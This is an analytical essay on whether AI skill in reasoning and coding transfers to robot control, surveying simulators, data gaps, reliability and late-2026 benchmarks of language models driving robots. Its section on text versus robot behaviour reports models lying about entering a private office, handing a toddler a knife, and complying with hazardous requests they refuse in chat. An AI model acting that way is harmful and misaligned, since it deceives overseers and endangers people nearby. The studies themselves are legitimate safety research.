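If the simulator sets the friction coefficient at 0.5, a grip of 3 newtons is enough to hold a glass, and the robot may learn to use 4 to be safe. But if the real glass is wet and the coefficient is 0.3, holding it takes 5 newtons, so the robot drops it. Developers can help the robot cope with different surfaces by varying the friction during training, but a grip that holds every wet glass may crush a paper cup, so the robot still has to sense what it is holding.

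Moravec's explanation implies that walking should be harder to automate than hammering, because animals were walking hundreds of millions of years before anyone held a hammer. The quality of the simulator better explains why walking has proved easier. Lee thinks most office work also suffers from a sim-to-real gap, because it involves other people, whose behaviour nobody can simulate well. On this view, how well a task can be simulated matters more than whether it is mental or physical.

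The entries in the table can change. Mathematics in ordinary language could not be verified easily until developers learned to translate it into Lean. Fan hopes for a similar change in robotics, and Nvidia has built a simulator called Dream Dojo that generates what a robot would see after each movement, without using equations of physics. MuZero also planned with a learned model, but only after enormous amounts of practice. Fan concedes that video models sometimes take invalid shortcuts, and one solved mazes by sometimes ignoring their geometry.

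### The 100,000-year data gap

Robots that can't learn everything in a simulator need data from the real world. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large model of text and images. The largest collection of robot data at the time contained about one year of recordings, which had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, he writes, it would take 100,000 years to collect as much training data for a robot as ChatGPT had.

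The figure of 100,000 years is reasonable. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) gives 15 trillion tokens as the training data of one language model, Meta's Llama. If a token is about three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute without ever stopping, the time needed is

15 trillion × 0.75 / 250 = 45 billion minutes

or about 86,000 years.

The conclusion about robots depends much more on the rate of data collection. Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort packages, although this data covers a narrow range of movements. If the world collected one year of data in the first year and doubled the amount annually, it would pass 100,000 years of data in the 17th year. With tenfold annual growth, it would take six years. About 800,000 robots, teleoperated for three hours a day, could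 collect that much in a single year, though this would be extremely expensive.

Video might shorten the wait. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, much of it showing people cook, fold and stack things. He doubts that it will help much, because computers can't recover exact three-dimensional finger movements from two-dimensional video. Fan's Ego-Scale partly addresses this problem, because its training included tracking of people's hands. Fan thinks developers could collect 10 million hours of such video within a year. That is about 1,140 years of video, or just over 1% of Goldberg's target.

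Nobody knows whether 100,000 years is the right target, because an hour of reading and an hour of folding laundry don't contain comparable information. Goldberg suspects that robots will need more data than language models because their task is more complex. But better methods sometimes overcome a shortage of data. Hassabis recalls that biologists had determined only about 150,000 protein structures when DeepMind set out to predict the rest, and that most people thought it would take another 10 or 20 years to have enough data and suitable algorithms. DeepMind's AlphaFold succeeded anyway. However, a protein has a definite structure that researchers can use to check a prediction.

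Goldberg agrees with Sutton that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he does not expect them within ten years. Until then, he recommends combining learned skills with conventional engineering to build robots that are good enough to sell, as Ambi and Waymo do. These robots collect data while they work, which helps them learn related tasks. He differs from Fan mainly on timing and on which data will matter. Both men have a commercial interest in their positions.

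### Fifty steps in a row

Even a well-trained robot has to be reliable, because a household job consists of many steps. Suppose that clearing a table and loading a dishwasher takes 50 steps, such as grasping a plate or opening a drawer, and that the robot succeeds at each with a probability of 99%. If one failure spoils the job and the steps are independent, the robot completes it with a probability of

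0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 60%. A visitor who watched a few steps would think the robot nearly perfect, but its owner would find the job unfinished two days out of five. To finish 99 times in 100, the robot would need a success rate of about 99.98% per step, or one failure in 5,000 steps instead of one in 100.

In Wiener's terms, housework is more like chess than mathematics, since one careless move can lose everything. Similarly, Hassabis said of AI agents in general that being good at 95% of a task is not enough if people want to hand over all of it.

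This calculation is too pessimistic for a robot that can correct its mistakes. If the robot always notices a failed step and can try once more with the same chance of success, only one step in 10,000 fails, and it finishes the job 99.5% of the time. But some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone. If half of the failures are of this kind, the robot finishes only about 78% of the time. The result therefore depends heavily on how often a robot notices a mistake in time and how often the mistake can be undone, and a success rate for single steps measures neither.

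Robots can also recover from errors with human help. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a person picks it up. This takes little labor in a warehouse where one worker can look after several machines, but a household robot that needed help as often would save its owner little work.

### What would count against each argument

The dated claims are the easiest to check. Fan's two or three years for the physical Turing test end in April 2029 at the latest, and Hassabis's two years for a breakthrough end in January 2028. But almost any impressive robot could count as a breakthrough, and a missed date would count against the forecast without showing that the reasoning behind it was wrong. These observations would bear more directly on the reasoning:

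| Argument | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Erdil: the skills that evolution refined most will come last | Robots do most plumbing and surgery before AI can do most research and software engineering |
| Narayanan: the paradox comes from the choice of tasks | In a random sample of tasks, those that are hard for people usually prove easy for machines |
| RoboCup's founders: football is a better test than chess | Robots beat the world champions but can't learn ordinary chores |
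| Fan: robots will follow the path of language models | Prediction error keeps falling with more video, but robots stop getting better at real jobs |
| Hassabis in 2025: understanding is what robots lack | Much better models make little difference, and skilled human operators fail with the same hands |
| Newman: many separate problems remain | One training method solves most of them on existing hardware |
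| Lee: most handling is too hard to simulate | A robot trained almost entirely in simulation handles ropes and full glasses in unfamiliar homes |
| Goldberg: robots need far more real data | A robot becomes skilled at many unfamiliar tasks after training on only a few years of robot data |
| The reliability sum: small failure rates ruin long jobs | Robots with a 1% failure rate per step routinely finish long jobs because they recover from their mistakes |

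## Robot trials up to late 2026

Roboticists now produce skilled robots in three main ways. Some train a policy for a single sport in a simulator, as DeepMind did for board games. Others train a robot model on recordings of robots at work. Since September 2026, some have also connected a general language model to a robot and let the model choose the movements. This last approach is the most relevant to transfer, because the same models also write software and prove theorems.

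### Drone racing and table tennis

The methods behind AlphaZero carry over most easily to sports. Swift, an autonomous drone from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions on a seven-gate course, in results published in 2023. It learned to fly by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which took less than an hour on one computer. Its developers then compared real flights with simulated ones, added the differences to the simulator and trained Swift further, which narrowed the sim-to-real gap. A drone only as good as its opponents would win at least 15 of 25 races about 21% of the time, so the score alone is weak evidence that Swift was better, though it also set the fastest time.

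A fixed course removes much of what makes robotics difficult. The developers knew where every gate stood, so the simulator could include everything that mattered, and they could reward the drone for getting closer to the next gate. Swift also never had to grip anything. The human pilots were more adaptable, because they could keep flying after a crash if the drone still worked, which Swift had not learned to do.

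Sony's table tennis robot, Ace (2026), has similar advantages. The rules fix the size of the table and the weight of the ball, and a computer can calculate the ball's flight from gravity, air resistance and spin. The opponent is less predictable, but affects the robot almost entirely through the ball's flight. The robot's policy therefore doesn't need to be broad, but it must be very fast, because a ball moving at 10 metres a second crosses the table in about 0.27 seconds.

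### How a robot model works

Household and factory robots need broader policies, and developers usually build these from language models. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the approach to RT-2, a Google model from July 2023. According to *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), Google took a language model that could interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. RT-2 takes a camera image and an instruction, then outputs numbers that describe where the gripper should go and how it should turn.

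If the instruction is to pick up a banana, three of the numbers might specify a gripper position 5 centimetres above it, three more might specify that the fingers point straight down, and a seventh might specify that they stay open. Ordinary geometry then gives the joint angles. For example, if an arm has two segments of 30 centimetres each and the target is 30 centimetres from the shoulder, the segments form two sides of an equilateral triangle, so the angle at the elbow is 60 degrees. The robot moves, takes another picture and repeats the process.

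The largest version of RT-2 could do this only one to three times a second, which is too slow for many tasks. Newer models such as π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, add a separate network for movement. This network starts with random numbers and adjusts them in several steps until they describe a plausible movement.

### What robot models could do in early 2026

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed 14 tasks in February and assigned each to one of five stages.

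| Stage | Industrial | Household | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Assemble IKEA furniture | Cook simple meals | – |
| Serious limits, even in a laboratory | Connect cables inside a computer; insert small objects | Water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash | – |
| Works in a laboratory | Sort packages | Fold laundry; tidy a bedroom | – |
| Trial use | – | – | Carry a person through a building; deliver food |
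| Commercial use | Pick items of varying weight and fragility | – | Inspect things underwater |

They explain that navigation is ahead because small errors matter less there. A robot that crosses a room 10 centimetres off course will still arrive, but one that reaches for a glass with the same error will miss it or knock it over.

Reliability was highest where the objects hardly varied. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, at about 60% of human speed, and succeeded 99.4% of the time. Physical Intelligence reported success rates of 95% for T-shirts and shorts but 75% for harder items such as jeans, which took its robots at least ten times as long as a person. In an uncut hour-long video, a humanoid from Figure handled packages with a claimed accuracy of 95%, but was about four times slower than a worker. Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the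 main obstacle, since a household robot can work while its owner is out.

They were more concerned about transfer to new objects and places, which developers seldom demonstrated. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 was an exception. After training on data from about 104 homes, it could tidy bedrooms in other homes almost as well as a comparison model trained in those homes, though it often failed on the first try. Price was another obstacle. Figure's humanoid cost $130,000, while Rivière and Denain thought a large consumer market would open at around $20,000 if a robot could clean and fold laundry with more than 90% reliability.

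The roboticist Benjie Holson set a series of household challenges, including using a key and spreading peanut butter. He expected them to require robots with a sense of touch and more capable hands. Physical Intelligence completed many of them within months, using robots with cameras and simple grippers. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson admits that he "wildly underestimated" such robots. He had assumed that a robot would need to feel the key, but enough video demonstrations could replace the sense of touch.

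This is a good example of a test that was named in advance and passed sooner than its author expected. But the robots succeeded in only about 52% of attempts on average, and Physical Intelligence had collected new training data for each task, usually less than nine hours of it. Rivière and Denain found no evidence that the robot could open other locks. In April, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks.

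### A language model takes control of the arm

OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, emphasised the model's skills in areas such as software engineering, science and computer use, and reported that it scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath. OpenAI also showed Astra building three-dimensional models of a house and a car's transmission, which made people wonder whether it could control a robot. The next week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams found the result "astonishingly good" after five attempts.

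In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. At each turn, Astra receives pictures from three cameras and the numerical position and angle of both grippers. It replies with new target positions, and ordinary software plans the movement. On the next turn, Astra also receives how far the gripper ended up from its target. Astra has up to 100 turns per attempt. No other trained network helps it, and the researchers did not change its weights.

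Astra made 2,100 attempts and ranked above all 40 robot models on the public leaderboard.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5, the best robot model | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 5.5% |
| Many steps | 8.3% | 19.5% | 14.7% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 4.6% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 6.9% |

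Astra's lead came from tasks that depend on understanding what to do. It succeeded in 60% of attempts to arrange objects into the largest possible number, where no robot model reached 5%. But it built a tower of blocks in only 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best robot model, because it tended to misjudge its movements. In one attempt it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. It also failed every attempt at a noughts-and-crosses task that one robot model completed 59% of the time. Astra can presumably play noughts and crosses, so its difficulty was probably in handling the pieces.

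The comparison was slightly unfair to the robot models, because Astra also received a written description of each task and how it was scored. This can't explain much of Astra's success, though, since GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash received the same information and completed only 0.9% and 1.9% of the tasks.

Two months before Astra appeared, Anthropic published a study in which leading language models controlled a simulated arm directly. Zhang and colleagues report that these models completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks. The models did better when they supervised a robot model and could overrule its movements, but the pair still did slightly worse than the robot model alone. The strongest supervisors did help on tasks that the robot model could not do by itself.

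Other tests confirmed that Astra was a large improvement. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite *Astranomy*, a study by Nvidia, along with the RoboDojo results as evidence that Astra beat the best robot models at handling objects. Huxiu's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, reports a much stronger claim by Nvidia's Jim Fan. He said his team put Astra into their existing robot software the day it was released and overnight reached about 99% on all their benchmarks.

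### How much time and money success takes

Fan's 99% and the 22% on RoboDojo need not conflict, since scores depend heavily on the tasks, the software around the model and the number of chances it gets. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence? (2026)*, a report from the Chinese AI company SenseTime, shows how much the last two matter. The researchers let Astra study recorded demonstrations beforehand and write itself notes and small programs, and they allowed it up to ten times the usual number of steps. With this help, Astra completed 81.9% of the RoboDojo tasks, about three times as many as within the normal limit.

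These long attempts took more than three hours on average. Even on a set of easier tasks that Astra almost always completed, an attempt took nearly an hour and used about a million tokens, which the researchers estimate cost roughly one dollar.

SenseTime's researchers also tried combining Astra with π0.5, which is much faster but understands less.

| Who chooses the movements | Success on RoboDojo | Tokens (millions) |
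|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | – |
| π0.5, with goals set by Astra | 5.8% | 0.4 |
| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| π0.5 proposes four movements at a time, and Astra can change them | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| Astra, after studying demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 |
| π0.5 proposes movements, and Astra reviews them after studying demonstrations | 54.2% | 19.3 |

Correcting π0.5's movements helped, but telling it what to do next didn't. Reviewing the movements in groups of four worked slightly better than reviewing each one, and used far fewer tokens. The best combination succeeded more than three times as often as Astra alone, but cost over seven times as much.

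More steps help only if the robot can undo its mistakes. In one attempt, Astra tipped over a cup, set it upright and went on pouring, but it could not put the spilled liquid back. In another, it stored a laptop and hung up a pair of headphones, then pulled the headphones off their stand while adjusting them. Astra also sometimes misjudged whether it had finished. In one case, a mug's handle overlapped a peg from the camera's angle, so Astra concluded that the mug was hanging there, but the mug ended up on the table.

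Decision time matters more outside a simulator, where physics can't be paused. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robot company Galbot reports that Astra controlled a simulated humanoid for 30 seconds of walking. This took 250 decisions averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about 2 hours and 46 minutes in total, and the simulator paused during each one. A real humanoid would have fallen over during the first decision unless a faster program kept it upright. Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) gives a delay of 18.56 seconds for a single decision and compares this with a BMW production line that needs a part loaded every 37 seconds, which would give Astra time for about two decisions per part.

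Researchers disagree about whether this rules out general models as robot controllers. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model could become very good at both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton thought Astra was too slow to react to sudden changes. Astra is also too large to run on a robot, so the robot would still need a small model in case it lost its internet connection. The combination of Astra and π0.5 suggests that the two kinds of model may work best together, at least for now.

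### Results on real robots

SenseTime's researchers also tested Astra on eight real robots, from single arms to a humanoid. Astra had no demonstrations to study and usually had an hour for each attempt. Huxiu's article describes several trials on real arms, and *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests on a real robot with two arms.

| Reported by | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
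| SenseTime | Pick up and place rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| SenseTime | Fold cloth, on one of the arms | 2 of 4 |
| SenseTime | Drive around and search for something | 9 of 23 |
| SenseTime | Insert a plug | 0 of 11 |
| Huxiu | Put a block in a bowl | 19 of 20 |
| Huxiu | Fit a round puzzle piece into its slot | 2 of 20 |
| Huxiu | Put a pen in a holder | Took 4 hours and $55 |
| Toropov | Select the right object, harder version | 90%, at about $5 per attempt |

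As in the simulator, Astra is reliable when a loose grip on a solid object is enough, and poor when parts have to fit together. In Toropov's test, conventional control software succeeded only 30% of the time. But Astra succeeded 25% of the time on an easier test when it had to choose from a list of ready-made movements instead of controlling the arm from what it saw. Its advantage evidently came from looking at the scene and adjusting the movement, rather than from planning alone.

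Astra also found ways to see better. When it tried to put a flower into a vase with one arm, the gripper's camera didn't show the opening, and the flower fell beside the vase. On a robot with two arms, Astra moved the free arm until its camera showed the opening, and then succeeded. SenseTime's researchers point out that a robot model would seldom learn this from human demonstrations, because a person operating a robot usually watches the scene directly and has no reason to move a camera.

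Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots because Astra repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. *VICTR* (2026) describes Astra as a capable planner in trials on a real two-armed robot, but reports that robot models still carried out the movements better.

### A chess problem and a dishwasher

In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a test with ten household and light industrial tasks, following an earlier test with real robot arms. A language model controls a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each task, the model gets five practice attempts and may keep only the notes and programs it writes. It then makes ten scored attempts in new rooms with different lighting and furniture.

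In one task, the robot faces a chessboard on which Black can give checkmate in one move. Shannon's method would find the move almost instantly by checking a few dozen candidates. The robot also has to see where the pieces are, pick up the right one, set it down on the right square and let go, which a person did for Deep Blue. An attempt succeeds only if the board then shows the mating position and the robot's hand is open.

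| Model | Score out of 100 | Successful attempts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

The score includes credit for partial success. GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes in playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to its goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model managed to leave any laundry in the washing machine.

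Figure's humanoid had already loaded a dishwasher by February, at about 60% of a person's speed, so the limits of existing robot hardware can't fully explain the language models' failure. The comparison doesn't show that Figure's method is better, because Figure trained its robot for such work and showed it in a kitchen the company chose, while the language models had five practice attempts and were then tested in new rooms.

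### The same models in text and in a robot

A language model controlling a robot can clearly use some of what it knows, since it recognises objects and follows instructions. Several studies have tested whether its judgement carries over as well. In December Bhamidipaty and colleagues, in a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in text and then controlling a simulated robot. In text the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings and did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had.

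The researchers designed these situations to bring out failures, so the figures don't show how often these failures would happen in a home. The failures also have different causes, such as poor perception when a model doesn't realise what it is carrying, and dishonesty when it denies entering the office despite suspecting that it did.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) presents stronger evidence that perception isn't the whole explanation. Several models refused 84% of hazardous requests presented as text addressed to a robot, but only 19% of the same requests when they controlled a simulated arm directly. A list of the objects in the scene made no difference. With the same list, the models refused a request involving a brick in 68 of 70 text trials and in none of the robot trials. Six of the models also controlled a real arm in 612 trials and refused 18% of the time, nearly the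 same rate as in the simulator.

*SayDo* (2026) also found that models mostly notice the hazard. For open-weight models, the rate of unsafe actions in text did not reliably predict the rate in a robot. GPT models, and to a lesser extent Claude Fable 5.2, were sometimes cautious in safe versions of a scene too, which suggests that they were reacting to the kind of scene instead of working out whether it was dangerous.

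These safety studies also matter for the argument from mathematics to robotics, because a model can state the right answer in words and still fail to act on it when its output is a series of movements. The transfer experiments with smaller models found a similar failure when training in one subject did not help in another, but in the safety studies the subject is the same and only the form of the answer changes.

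### Simulators, small samples and interested testers

Most of the trials took place in simulators because tests on real robots are slow and expensive, and someone has to put everything back after each attempt. Simulators can overstate or understate a model's ability. They let it think for hours and make mistakes without consequences, but they may also get the friction or weight of an object wrong. For simple tasks, simulated results have closely matched those on real robots so far. SenseTime's researchers found that picking up rigid objects worked about as well on real robots as in simulation, and *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* found nearly identical refusal rates in both. The same may not be true of tasks involving plugs or cloth.

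The samples from real robots are also small. A robot with a true success rate of 80% would succeed in at least 17 of 18 attempts about 10% of the time, so SenseTime's result doesn't prove that Astra is 95% reliable even at its best task. The 11 failures with plugs are clearer evidence of a weakness, but are still compatible with a success rate of 20%.

Many of the testers have something to gain. Toropov's employer, Toloka, sells data for training AI. Galbot builds robots, and SenseTime develops its own models. Robocurve, which makes free software for testing robots, told potential supporters that "whoever builds the trusted measure of robot capability" will become the reference for everyone. That gives a company reason to be accurate, but also to publish striking results quickly. Leaderboards have other problems. On one, RoboArena, volunteers compare pairs of robot models, and *What Do Robotics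 Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. If a team abandons comparisons that are going badly for its model, the model will look better than it is.

Academic groups and companies with competing interests all found that Astra was unusually good at understanding tasks, bad at precision and very slow, so these broad findings don't depend on any one tester.

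### Playground's extrapolation

Playground, a company that sells evaluations of robot models, used such results to make the boldest quantitative forecast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many benchmarks into a single rating that works like a chess rating. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. In November GPT-6.2 Astra had a rating of 2051, compared with about 1250 for π0, the best model of October 2024. Its odds of outscoring π0 are therefore

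10^((2051 − 1250)/400) ≈ 100

to one. The leading model's odds had doubled about every five months for two years, but since September they had doubled about every five weeks.

The best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks in a benchmark with real robots. A completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115, including the failed attempts. Playground calculates that if the recent pace continues for a year, the best model will finish nine in ten, each taking about 3 minutes and costing $12. At the slower pace of the previous two years, it would finish about a quarter.

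The fall in cost follows almost entirely from the rise in success. At one success in ten, a cost of $115 per completed task means about $11.50 per attempt. If nine attempts in ten succeed, the cost per completed task falls to

$11.50 / 0.9 ≈ $13

even if the attempts themselves get no cheaper. This part of the forecast is cautious, because the price of using a model of a given ability has been falling.

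The assumption about pace is much less secure, because the five-week doubling time depends heavily on two releases. By Playground's own figures, GPT-6.2 Astra was rated 317 points above the original GPT-6 Astra, and 281 of those points came within eight days in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra appeared. In the two months before that, the leader's rating had risen by only about 36 points.

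However, progress on some tasks was broad. Playground has followed five benchmarks since January 2025. In August the best model succeeded at least 80% of the time on a quarter of their tasks, and by November the share had risen to 43%. Precision tasks, which had shown no measurable progress in the year to August, improved too. The forecast, unlike Moravec's, also starts from measured performance on robots. Rapid progress next year is a reasonable expectation, but three months of data are not enough to predict whether the hardest tasks will be nearly solved or only a quarter solved.

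### Is this transfer from coding and reasoning?

If robot control is a by-product of general ability, models that are better at programming should also be better at controlling robots. In Playground's data, the rankings of 21 language models on these two skills had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical order. Part of this correlation is to be expected, since the models in the index control robots by writing programs.

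The newest leaders have higher robot ratings than their programming scores predict, GPT-6.2 Astra by 382 points and Claude Fable 5.2 by 190. Taking general intelligence scores into account reduces these gaps only slightly, to 362 and 186. Between Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, the average position in programming rankings rose from the 64th to the 84th percentile, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the robot rating rose by 317 points, while the average programming position rose from the 79th to the 86th percentile.

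Playground believes that some companies have begun to train their models specifically for robots, though it acknowledges that its public results aren't enough to identify the cause. The explanation is plausible, since Huxiu reports that OpenAI leased a large site for robotics in March and increased its robotics hiring in September. If Playground is right, the November results are partly evidence of how quickly a general model can learn robotics from suitable training, and weaker evidence of what it gains from mathematics and programming alone.

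The original Astra is a better candidate for transfer. It is not far above the programming trend, and its strengths on RoboDojo are ones a model could have acquired outside robotics, such as interpreting an unusual instruction or judging where things are in a picture. It also adapted to situations that a robot model would rarely meet in training. Zhang and colleagues chose eight scenes in which Astra could pick up the right object. When they turned the camera images upside down, it still succeeded in all eight. When they reversed the directions of movement, it succeeded in four, and in one of those it noted that it had confused forward with back and corrected itself.

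But strength in reasoning and programming is not enough. GPT-5.5 is a capable programmer, yet it completed less than 1% of the RoboDojo tasks. Williams connects the difference between GPT-5.5 and Astra with the improved spatial reasoning that OpenAI's three-dimensional models had shown. That would still be transfer, from designing objects on a screen to handling them, but it would have little to do with proving theorems. OpenAI could also have included robot data in Astra's training. An experiment like Huan and colleagues' could settle whether such data explains the difference, but it would require training two copies of a model like Astra, one with robot data and one without, which only a few companies could afford.
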